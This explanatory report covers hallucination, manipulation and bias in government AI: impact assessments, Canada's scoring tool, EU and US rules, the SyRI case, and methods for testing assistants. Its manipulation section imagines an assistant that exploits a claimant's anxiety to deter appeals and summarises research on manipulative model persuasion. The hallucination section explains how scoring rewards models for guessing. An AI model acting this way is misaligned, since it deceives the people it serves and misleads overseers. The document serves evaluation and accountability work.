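# Finding and reducing hallucination, manipulation and bias in public-sector AI

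## The three harms and where public bodies meet them

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer citizens' questions, draft letters, summarise case files, choose which benefit claims to investigate and match faces against watchlists. Much of this work uses two kinds of software. An AI assistant uses a language model to answer questions or to draft and summarise text. A risk-scoring model gives each case a number that officials use to decide whom to check, investigate or put first in the queue. Three harms recur: confident false statements (hallucination), influence that bypasses a person's judgement (manipulation), and errors or burdens that fall more heavily on some groups than on others (bias).

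The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, surveyed its members on their use of AI. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 countries (97%) use AI in at least one area of government. Thirty-one use it for internal processes and 27 in public services, but only 13 use it in making policy. About 64% use generative AI, which writes text or makes images. The answers describe 2023 and 2024, and neither Germany nor the United States took part, so present use is probably wider.

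The US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses across 56 agencies, with the Pentagon and the intelligence services exempt, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The growth rate is less certain. GovExec reports a 105% rise in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, based on a fuller count for 2024. Agencies report their own uses, and clearer instructions probably account for part of the increase.

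Britain has no total count of the AI tools its public bodies use. The government acknowledged that no single mandatory mechanism counts every tool in operation, in an answer to a parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*. Spending gives a rough idea of the scale. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group, cites more than 1,500 public contracts for AI worth a reported £3.35 billion.

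### How the two kinds of system work

A language model is a neural network, a large mesh of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. They collect and clean a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and run it through the network. At each point the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold a great deal of information about language and the world. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and connect it to other software such as a chat window, content filters or a search tool.

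When a citizen types a question, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After the words "You must appeal within", the model might give "one" a probability of 60% and "three" a probability of 25%. This process does not include looking up the law. Many public bodies therefore add a search step, which gives the model passages from official guidance along with the question. Newer models also produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. Both additions reduce errors, but Bengio and colleagues judged in early 2026 that current techniques still did not meet the requirements of many high-stakes settings.

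A risk-scoring model is trained on past cases with known results. Suppose a benefits agency holds 50,000 old claims, each labelled "overpaid" or "correct". Training on such data is called supervised learning, the standard term and the one used in the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (UK Government, 2025), because every example comes with an answer. The software finds details that tend to accompany the label "overpaid", perhaps irregular earnings or a recent change of address, and gives each a weight. It then uses the weights to score a new claim, say 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agency flags claims that score above a threshold it has chosen. If the threshold is 0.75, this claim goes to an investigator. A lower threshold would catch more overpayments but put more honest people under investigation, and no calculation can settle how many such investigations are justified for each extra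 overpayment caught. Face-matching software also has a threshold, and returns a match when the similarity between two faces is above it.

The labels need as much scrutiny as the arithmetic because they often record an official's past decision, which may not have been accurate or fair. Zuiderveen Borgesius's study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants using its own earlier admissions. Admissions staff had apparently favoured men and applicants without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their preferences. Police data can mislead in a similar way. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more closely, they record more crime there, and a model built on those records will rate the neighbourhood as more dangerous even if its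 true crime rate is average.

Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem of bias, because other variables can act as proxies for them. A postcode, for example, can stand in for ethnicity because the two are correlated.

### Hallucination, manipulation and bias

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false, or that its sources do not support. For example, a tenant might ask a council's AI assistant how long she has to appeal against a housing decision. If it answers three months when the limit is one month, she may miss the deadline. If an assistant summarises a file and describes a man as living alone when the file contains nothing about this, the statement is a hallucination even if he does live alone.

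Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. Suppose an agency configures its assistant to reduce appeals. Once a claimant mentions that she suffers from anxiety, every reply dwells on how stressful hearings are. Each sentence may be accurate, but the replies exploit her fear and leave out her chance of winning, which she needs to know to decide whether to appeal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), similarly classes manipulation as a form of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence that a person is free to examine and reject.

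Algorithmic bias occurs when a system's errors or burdens fall systematically more on some groups of people than on others. For example, a risk-scoring model for benefit fraud might flag 2 in every 100 honest claimants born in the country and 6 in every 100 born abroad. Honest claimants born abroad would then face three times the risk of an investigation, even if no official intended the gap and the model had no field for country of birth.

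The harms require different kinds of evidence. A checker can establish a hallucination by comparing one answer with a reliable source. A single flagged claim is almost no evidence of bias, because any model flags some honest claimants. To detect bias, a checker has to compare outcomes between groups across many cases.

Transcripts are a poor guide to how manipulation affects people. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, most of whom discussed public policy, finance or health with one of Google's models. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. Measuring these changes also counts people who were persuaded by fair arguments. The researchers also consider a manipulative attempt wrong in itself, even when it fails, because it disrespects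 the person's ability to decide. A public body therefore has reason to examine both what its assistant produces and how it affects the people who use it.

In practice the harms overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that language models tend to perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. If an assistant gives more false answers in Somali than in English, each false answer is a hallucination, and the difference between the languages is a bias.

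Omission is harder to see. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made two versions of each, identical except for the person's sex. Language models then summarised both. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used terms for physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of the word "disabled" referred to men. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

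Made-up diagnoses explain very little of this gap. Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 made-up diagnoses in almost 1.6 million checks. What Gemma's summaries included was mostly true, so a reviewer who checked one against its file for false statements would probably have passed it. Social workers allocate care according to need, so a woman could get less help if a summary plays down her illnesses, though Rickman did not track the effect on actual decisions. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the finding may not apply to their successors. But the contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma is a good reason for an authority to test the particular model it means to use.

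### What is different about public power

Companies use the same technology as public bodies, often from the same suppliers, but their customers can usually buy elsewhere if a chatbot gives poor answers. A person claiming a disability benefit can deal with only one agency, and its decision has legal force. It can stop a payment, create a debt or open an investigation. A claimant in this position cannot meaningfully consent to the use of AI or withdraw from it.

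Public authorities must also generally give reasons for their decisions, so that the people affected can contest them. AI can make this harder. Brookings points out that staff can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but when an AI system suggests refusing a benefit or flagging a person for investigation, the reasoning may be difficult to explain or even to reproduce. Mackenzie-Gray Scott would legally ban public-sector systems whose errors their own engineers cannot explain. Applied strictly, that rule might exclude most language models, even from uses where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. The case for the rule is stronger when a system is used to refuse benefits than when it is used to write the first draft of a newsletter.

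Equal treatment is also a legal obligation. Many countries forbid discrimination based on protected characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability, and British public bodies must also consider how their policies affect equality. Using a supplier does not remove these obligations, but it can make them harder to meet. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed American federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the developer.

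An automated system repeats the same error every time the same circumstances arise, whereas caseworkers' errors vary from person to person. According to the OECD, Askur, a chatbot on the Icelandic government's central portal, handles 90% of citizens' correspondence there, so one wrong passage in its material could reach nearly everyone who writes in about that subject. Repeated errors of this kind did grave damage in Australia's Robodebt scheme and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. However, an authority that finds such a fault can correct it everywhere at once.

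Most authorities put an official between the system and the citizen. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, change or stop what a system does. It is a sensible safeguard, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens it. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives several causes: computer advice seems infallible, reviewers often lack the time or skill to form their own view, and following the machine lets them avoid some responsibility.

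Outsiders therefore need assurance as well as the knowledge that a human signs off. Assurance means measuring, testing and documenting a system so that others have grounds to trust or distrust it, and it lags well behind adoption. Only 14 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey require a risk assessment before use, 11 carry out audits afterwards and 8 have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints. The American inventory lists 445 uses as high-impact, meaning that the system's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. Brookings found that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information about how agencies control the risks. Safeguards may exist where this information is missing, but the public cannot tell whether they do.

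The practical work starts before any purchase, when the authority decides whether to use AI for the task at all. If it goes ahead, staff test the assistant for false answers before release and check the documents and case records it helps to write. They also measure whether errors affect some groups more than others, try to reduce any gaps, and check whether the fix worked. Assistants that talk to the public need tests for manipulation, and elections and public consultations need protections of their own. Human review comes next, starting with experimental evidence on how well people catch a machine's mistakes and then covering arrangements that help them do it. After launch, the authority still has to find harm that earlier checks missed and put it right for the people affected.

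## Deciding whether a system should be used at all

An impact assessment is a structured pre-use review of whom a system affects, how badly it can fail and what safeguards it needs. Its timing matters because once a department has signed a contract and announced a launch date, its staff have strong reasons to find the risks acceptable. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, Canadian federal departments must assess automated decision systems at the start of the design phase and again before launch. They must also consult their lawyers before they develop or buy a system.

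### Working through an assessment

Suppose a department that pays a disability benefit wants a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to investigate. It first states the model's purpose specifically enough that people can later tell whether the model worked. The purpose might be to raise the share of investigations that find an overpayment from one in ten to one in five, without opening more investigations. "Fighting fraud" would be too vague to check.

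Staff then list the people affected, including honest claimants whom the model will flag by mistake. If 95,000 of 100,000 claimants are honest and the model wrongly flags 2% of them, 1,900 honest people will face an investigation. Some will be too ill to answer letters or gather documents in time.

The same model can be tolerable in one procedure and dangerous in another, because the harm from a mistake depends largely on what officials do after the model flags a claimant. A wrongly flagged claimant may lose nothing if an official only rereads her file. But if the department suspends her payments while it investigates, she may fall behind with her rent and be evicted, and a back payment six months later will not reverse the eviction.

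The department also checks whether the law allows it to use each data source for this purpose, and whether past labels record real overpayments or only officials' suspicions. Some variables need particular care with this group of claimants. For example, missed appointments may be a sign of illness rather than dishonesty.

Alternatives without AI deserve the same scrutiny as the model. If most overpayments happen because people forget to report a change in earnings, a text-message reminder might prevent more of them than a model would catch, at lower cost and without false accusations. Random checks are another option, and they also show how common overpayments are.

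Finally, the department sets out its safeguards, such as a rule that no payment stops until an official has spoken to the claimant. It then decides whether to proceed, change the plan or stop. It might keep the model but use it only to choose files for rereading. It should stop if it has no legal basis for using the data, or if it cannot give claimants a reason they could contest. Managers should agree on such conditions before they see the results, because it is easy to relax a standard after a favoured project fails it.

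### How Canada turns answers into a score

Canada's questionnaire turns much of this reasoning into points. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the project (22 points), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the type of decision (8), its impact on people and the environment (52) and the data (55). The mitigation questions cover consultation and safeguards such as audit trails, data checks and ways to appeal.

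If the disability benefit model scores 28 points for impact, 30 for data and 32 across the other four areas, its raw impact score is 90. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the project at Level III of four. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it may deduct 15% from the raw score. The score then falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the project drops to Level II.

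The level determines the department's duties. The table combines the 2026 cut-offs with duties from the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood in April 2024. The Secretariat has since amended the directive, but the requirements for expert review and human involvement are still stricter at higher levels.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
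|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Requirements for training and public notice also increase with the level. At Level II, staff need only documentation about the system, while at Level IV they must take recurring courses and the department must verify that they have. Every project requires legal advice, tests for bias before launch, monitoring of outcomes and a way for people to challenge decisions.

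Raising the imaginary benefit model's mitigation score from 61 to 62 points moves it from Level III to Level II. The department then no longer needs a person to make the final decision or its most senior official to approve the launch. A discount for good safeguards is reasonable in principle, since it rewards departments for planning them, but it can remove other safeguards based on the department's own answers.

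The scoring can also understate danger because staff who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a protection it cannot confirm. On risk questions, however, a department that has not found out how long the harm from a wrong decision would last can score lower than one that knows it would last for years.

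The weights also mean that grave effects on people do not by themselves place a project in the top two levels. A system that scored all 60 points for the type of decision and its impact, and none elsewhere, would reach only 36% of the maximum, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a department should still treat the score as a minimum and add safeguards if the worst plausible error is severe.

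### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by their use instead of by a points score. Its high-risk list, Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It also covers systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. A list is harder to manipulate than a score, but it can miss harmful uses that legislators did not foresee.

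Article 27 of the Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most systems on the list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the six required elements:

- the process in which the authority will use the system
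- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the authority will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The authority must send the results to a regulator and update the assessment when circumstances change. The six elements do not include alternatives without AI, so an authority could complete the assessment without considering whether it needs the system.

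This duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Legislators delayed them mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Systems already in use on that date must comply only after a significant change in design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A ministry that launches a fraud model in early 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than three years before the high-risk duties apply.

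Other European duties are already in force. The postponement left in place the Act's prohibitions, including a ban on certain manipulative systems, and most of its transparency rules, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Data protection law separately requires an impact assessment when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Under the amended Article 27, authorities may reuse relevant parts of that assessment. This avoids duplication but may encourage them to treat harm to rights only as a privacy issue.

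American federal agencies have had to comply with comparable rules since 3 April 2026. The rules come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). They apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The trade news site FedScoop reports that the label applies whether or not a human is involved, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official review the output before a decision is made.

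For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before launch, complete an impact assessment, monitor for harm, train staff, provide human oversight and offer a remedy or appeal. According to a summary by the software company FairNow, the assessment documents the system's purpose, data quality, likely effects and costs, and includes an independent review. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies must make waivers public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

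A requirement can be waived if it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Small, short pilots can also be exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a trial with volunteers. It is harder to defend if a pilot affects people's benefits, and agencies are expected to let people opt out, but only where possible.

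Britain's equality duty is older and much more general, and it applies to public authorities' decisions whether or not they use software. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It does not require a particular form or a score, and an authority may go ahead with a policy that has unequal effects if it has properly considered them and the policy is otherwise lawful.

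The courts have nonetheless given the duty some force. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaigner Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty when using live facial recognition, because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased. A British authority must therefore do its own checks for bias and cannot rely on a supplier's assurance.

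### SyRI: when the legal basis fails

The Dutch government wrote SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, "system risk indication") into law without giving anyone a way to verify it. The system combined records on work, tax, property, housing, benefits and other matters to identify possible fraud. A model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable ones, and cases above a threshold became potential hits. Analysts then removed apparent errors and sent reports on the remaining people to the agencies that had requested the search. The government could keep a report for two years without telling the person it concerned.

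SyRI began with nearly a decade of pilots that had no specific legal basis, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. Parliament then passed a law to authorise it, with little debate and despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority. Civil society groups sued, and they won in February 2020.

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting benefit fraud and respecting private life, which Article 8 of the Convention protects. The risk model and its warning signs were secret, and neither the people concerned nor the court could verify them. The court accepted that benefit fraud was serious enough to justify a measure of this kind, and it did not require the government to prove beforehand that SyRI worked.

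Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out bias. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make links based on low income or an immigrant background. The court found that nobody could tell from the legislation whether the safeguards against this were sufficient, though it did not find that the system had made such links.

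The Dutch state argued that the one data protection impact assessment it made while Parliament was considering the law was enough for every later project. The court rejected this because the state had not explained why, and noted that there had been only five projects since the law took effect. It also criticised the absence of an independent review before each project. The committee that advised on projects represented bodies with their own interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding.

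The court ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI were not binding on the claimants and the people they represented. It did not order the state to publish the risk models. It also did not decide whether the law was clear enough to count as a legal basis, because the lack of safeguards already made it unlawful. For other authorities, the case means that using a system can be unlawful even if a statute permits it, and that a general assessment may not cover a particular project.

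### Whether assessments change decisions

In most of these schemes, the body that wants the system also assesses it. In Canada, the senior official responsible for the programme is normally also responsible for the questionnaire. The Treasury Board Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and outside experts review projects from Level II upwards. But even a project with the maximum number of risk points can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it.

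Public bodies also lack standards for a good answer. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Canadian directive, told parliamentarians that departments had looked for the bar they needed to meet and that "unfortunately, that wasn't developed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A law review article on the American rules, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), argues that agencies there also need "intermediate instruments" to turn broad principles into structures and procedures they can act on. Without them, two careful teams could assess the same system and reach different conclusions.

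Little direct evidence shows that an assessment has ever stopped a system, which may be partly due to how governments keep records. Canadian departments must publish the final assessment before launch, so a project abandoned at the design stage may leave no public record. Published assessments mostly describe systems that passed, so they cannot show how often the process prevents harm.

Compliance is easier to study, and it has been poor. Soon after Canada introduced its questionnaire, the only assessment submitted had come from the Treasury Board itself, according to a newspaper report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. Many more have appeared since. In the United States, Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) noted that earlier reviews had found weak and inconsistent implementation of three previous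 directives on AI.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done about the April 2026 deadline. Some, including the Labor Department and NASA, had met the requirements, others still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Some agencies had reclassified uses of AI so that those uses no longer counted as high-impact.

An agency may reclassify a system to correct an error or to evade the rules, and outsiders often cannot tell which. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (AI Analytics, 2026) reports that in the 2025 federal inventory, agencies judged 110 systems not to be high-impact even though the rules presume that systems of their kind are. They accepted the high-impact label for 445. Evasion would be harder if agencies had to explain these decisions publicly.

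Defenders of assessments reply that a published record is useful even when it does not change the initial decision, because outsiders can hold the authority to its promises. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance model include a commitment that staff will make random manual checks of claims where the model expects no change in benefit. A journalist or auditor can ask how many checks staff made and what they found. Without the document, few people outside the department would know about the promised checks.

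The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts that World Privacy Forum researchers (2024) interviewed a Canadian immigration and refugee lawyer who reads published assessments to understand how the immigration agency's algorithms affect his clients. One lawyer's experience does not show that the documents are complete or that many people consult them.

Britain had no such record, and the result was worse. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and scrutinised those at higher levels more closely. According to *When is a decision automated?*, the practice remained unknown until a migrants' rights charity and a law firm challenged it in 2020. Until then, applicants could not contest the use of their nationality because they did not know about it.

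Even when departments publish their assessments, they are still assessing themselves, so some reformers also want independent scrutiny. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration*, a template for legislation on algorithmic decision-making systems, provides for an expert audit, publication, repeated assessment, a supervisory authority and a complaints procedure. An outside auditor can challenge a department's optimistic answers before launch, while the department can still change or abandon the project cheaply.

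## Testing an assistant for false answers before release

Before releasing an AI assistant to the public, an authority needs to find out how often it gives false answers and how much harm they could cause. Staff need to test it with questions whose answers they already know. A demonstration is not enough, because false answers read as fluently as true ones. The causes of hallucination suggest which questions to include.

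### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It learns spelling and grammar well because millions of examples follow the same patterns, but many facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or job, so a model can give the right date only if its training text contained it. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

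They also derive a minimum error rate for such facts. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once. A model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The argument uses the mathematician Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample indicates how much the sample missed. The model has learned what a statement of a birthday looks like, so it fills these gaps with plausible dates, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

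Public services depend on many facts of this kind. A council's rule on parking permits may appear on only one web page, and the training data of a model trained last year can't include a deadline that changed last month. Report titles and case numbers are just as arbitrary, which helps explain the invented citations in some official papers.

In the second stage, developers refine the model and compare it with others on standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

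"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer scores zero. A model that is 80% likely to be right then loses one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point. Answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

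Human ratings can encourage guessing too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training a model on their preferences can therefore reward a plausible made-up answer more than "I don't know".

An authority can reduce its assistant's errors by narrowing what it will answer, though the assistant will then help fewer people. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline everything else. These positions are compatible, because the proof covers all possible questions and the database system would decline most of them.

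### What a published guessing rate measures

Suppliers and testing firms publish hallucination rates that seem to make a separate test unnecessary. One of the best known comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law and health. The models work from memory, without documents or a search tool. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. A separate model marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm then calculates:

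hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It excludes correct answers, so it differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). These figures are not comparable with those from 2025 because the firm had just removed the questions that models found too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

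The table converts published scores into results per 100 questions. It also includes Claude Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks first on the test. Some figures are calculated from others, and all are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
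| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, but it gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest. Argon is rarely wrong because it declines to answer about half the questions. Argon might be the better choice for a tax office with a good telephone helpline, since people who get no answer from the assistant can still call and speak to a person.

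The same model can have very different hallucination rates on different tests. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and then, later the same day, 2%, according to Fortune (2026). On AA-Omniscience, the model's rate was 50%. OpenAI used a different measure, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but a buyer who sees only one figure could draw the wrong conclusion. An authority should ask which questions the supplier used, whether the model could search for answers and what the percentage is a percentage of.

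Even a well-defined rate of false answers when a model answers from memory alone cannot predict how an assistant will perform when it is given official guidance. The rate is more useful as a hint of what the model may do when the guidance contains no answer.

### Building the test

Suppose a city wants an assistant that answers tenants' questions about housing. Staff first collect questions that tenants have asked, from call-centre records, emails and searches on the city's website. They keep the spelling mistakes and missing details, because questions written by officials are usually too clear. In an early pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, the few hallucinations came mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate queries, according to a government blog quoted by the public-sector magazine GPSJ.

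A random sample of these questions gives an estimate of the overall error rate. Staff should add a separate set of rare questions where a mistake would be serious, such as what to do when bailiffs are due tomorrow. If people might ask the assistant about voting, this set should include questions about registration deadlines. Staff should report the results for the two sets in separate columns, because including the high-risk questions in the average would distort it.

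Specialists then write a reference answer to each question and record the official page it comes from and the date they checked it. The reference must list the exceptions and conditions a full answer has to mention. Public Sector Network describes a reported case in which GOV.UK Chat left out a threshold and did not ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied.

Next, staff run the questions through the assistant and split each answer into separate claims. Imagine that a tenant asks how to challenge a housing decision, and the assistant replies that she has three months to appeal, that she should use the online form and that she can stay in her home until the appeal is over. The reply contains three claims, and the checker looks up each one:

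| Claim | Official guidance | Finding | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has three months to appeal | One month | False | She loses her right to appeal |
| She should use the online form | Online form or letter | True but incomplete | Some inconvenience |
| She can stay until the appeal is over | Does not mention this | Unsupported | She does not seek help before an eviction |

The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) separates several qualities that a single accuracy score would combine. An answer is grounded if it strictly follows the official pages the system retrieved, factually accurate if its facts agree with official sources, and complete if it includes all the necessary details. This distinction helps staff find the cause of an error. For example, if the assistant repeats an outdated page, its answer is grounded but false, and staff need to correct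 the page before adjusting the model.

Checkers also grade each error by its likely consequence. One serious error spoils the whole answer for the tenant, so the most useful figure is the share of answers that contain at least one. Counting claims instead can make an assistant look safer than it is. If every answer contained ten claims, one of them seriously wrong, the error rate would be 10% by claims and 100% by answers.

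Staff should include some questions that have no answer, such as questions about a grant that does not exist, a rule in another city or the likely outcome of a tenant's own case. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on invented concepts, models wrongly treated a concept as real in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. A tenant who has misheard the name of a scheme will usually ask how to apply for it, so the test should use questions that assume the scheme exists.

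A model can pass a test for false answers by declining almost every question. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, described the same share of subjects correctly, 38.8%. Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, against 58.7% for Gemma. Llama's result was clearly better, but three other models in the same test declined 49% to 56% of questions. Staff therefore need to count how often the assistant refuses questions it could have answered from official guidance. When it declines, it should tell people where to find reliable information.

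Because the software chooses among likely words, it can answer a question correctly once and falsely the next time. Staff should ask each question several times, and repeat the whole test whenever the model, its instructions or the guidance changes. They should also keep some questions hidden from the developers, who could otherwise correct only the tested answers and leave similar errors in place.

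### How much a clean result proves

If the assistant answers 300 randomly chosen questions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, each answer would have a 99% chance of being free of serious errors, so the chance of 300 such answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit of the failure rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*.

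At a rate of 1%, an assistant that answers 200,000 questions a year would give 2,000 seriously wrong answers. The city would need about 3,000 test answers with no serious errors to bring the upper limit down to one in a thousand. The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those the public will ask. If the sample contains no questions from people facing eviction, the result does not apply to them.

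GOV.UK Chat blocked all 508 attempts by users to trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response during two pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of similar attempts could still succeed. The true figure could be higher, since attackers look for methods that nobody has tried.

Few authorities have enough specialists to check thousands of answers, so many use a second language model as a grader. The grader makes mistakes of its own, and the city has to correct for them. Suppose it catches 80% of wrong answers, also flags 5% of sound ones, and flags 9% of all answers. If *e* is the true error rate, then:

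0.80 × *e* + 0.05 × (1 − *e*) = 0.09

This simplifies to 0.75 × *e* = 0.04, so *e* is about 0.053, or 5.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 53 are wrong. The grader catches 43 of them and misses 11 (rounded). It also flags 47 correct answers, so more than half of its 90 flags are false alarms.

The correction depends heavily on the two assumed rates. If the grader flags 8% of sound answers instead of 5%, the estimated error rate falls from 5.3% to 1.4%. If it catches only 60% of errors, the estimate rises to 7.3%. Staff can measure both rates by having specialists grade a random sample of answers without seeing the automated marks. The sample must include answers that the grader approved, because any errors it missed are among them.

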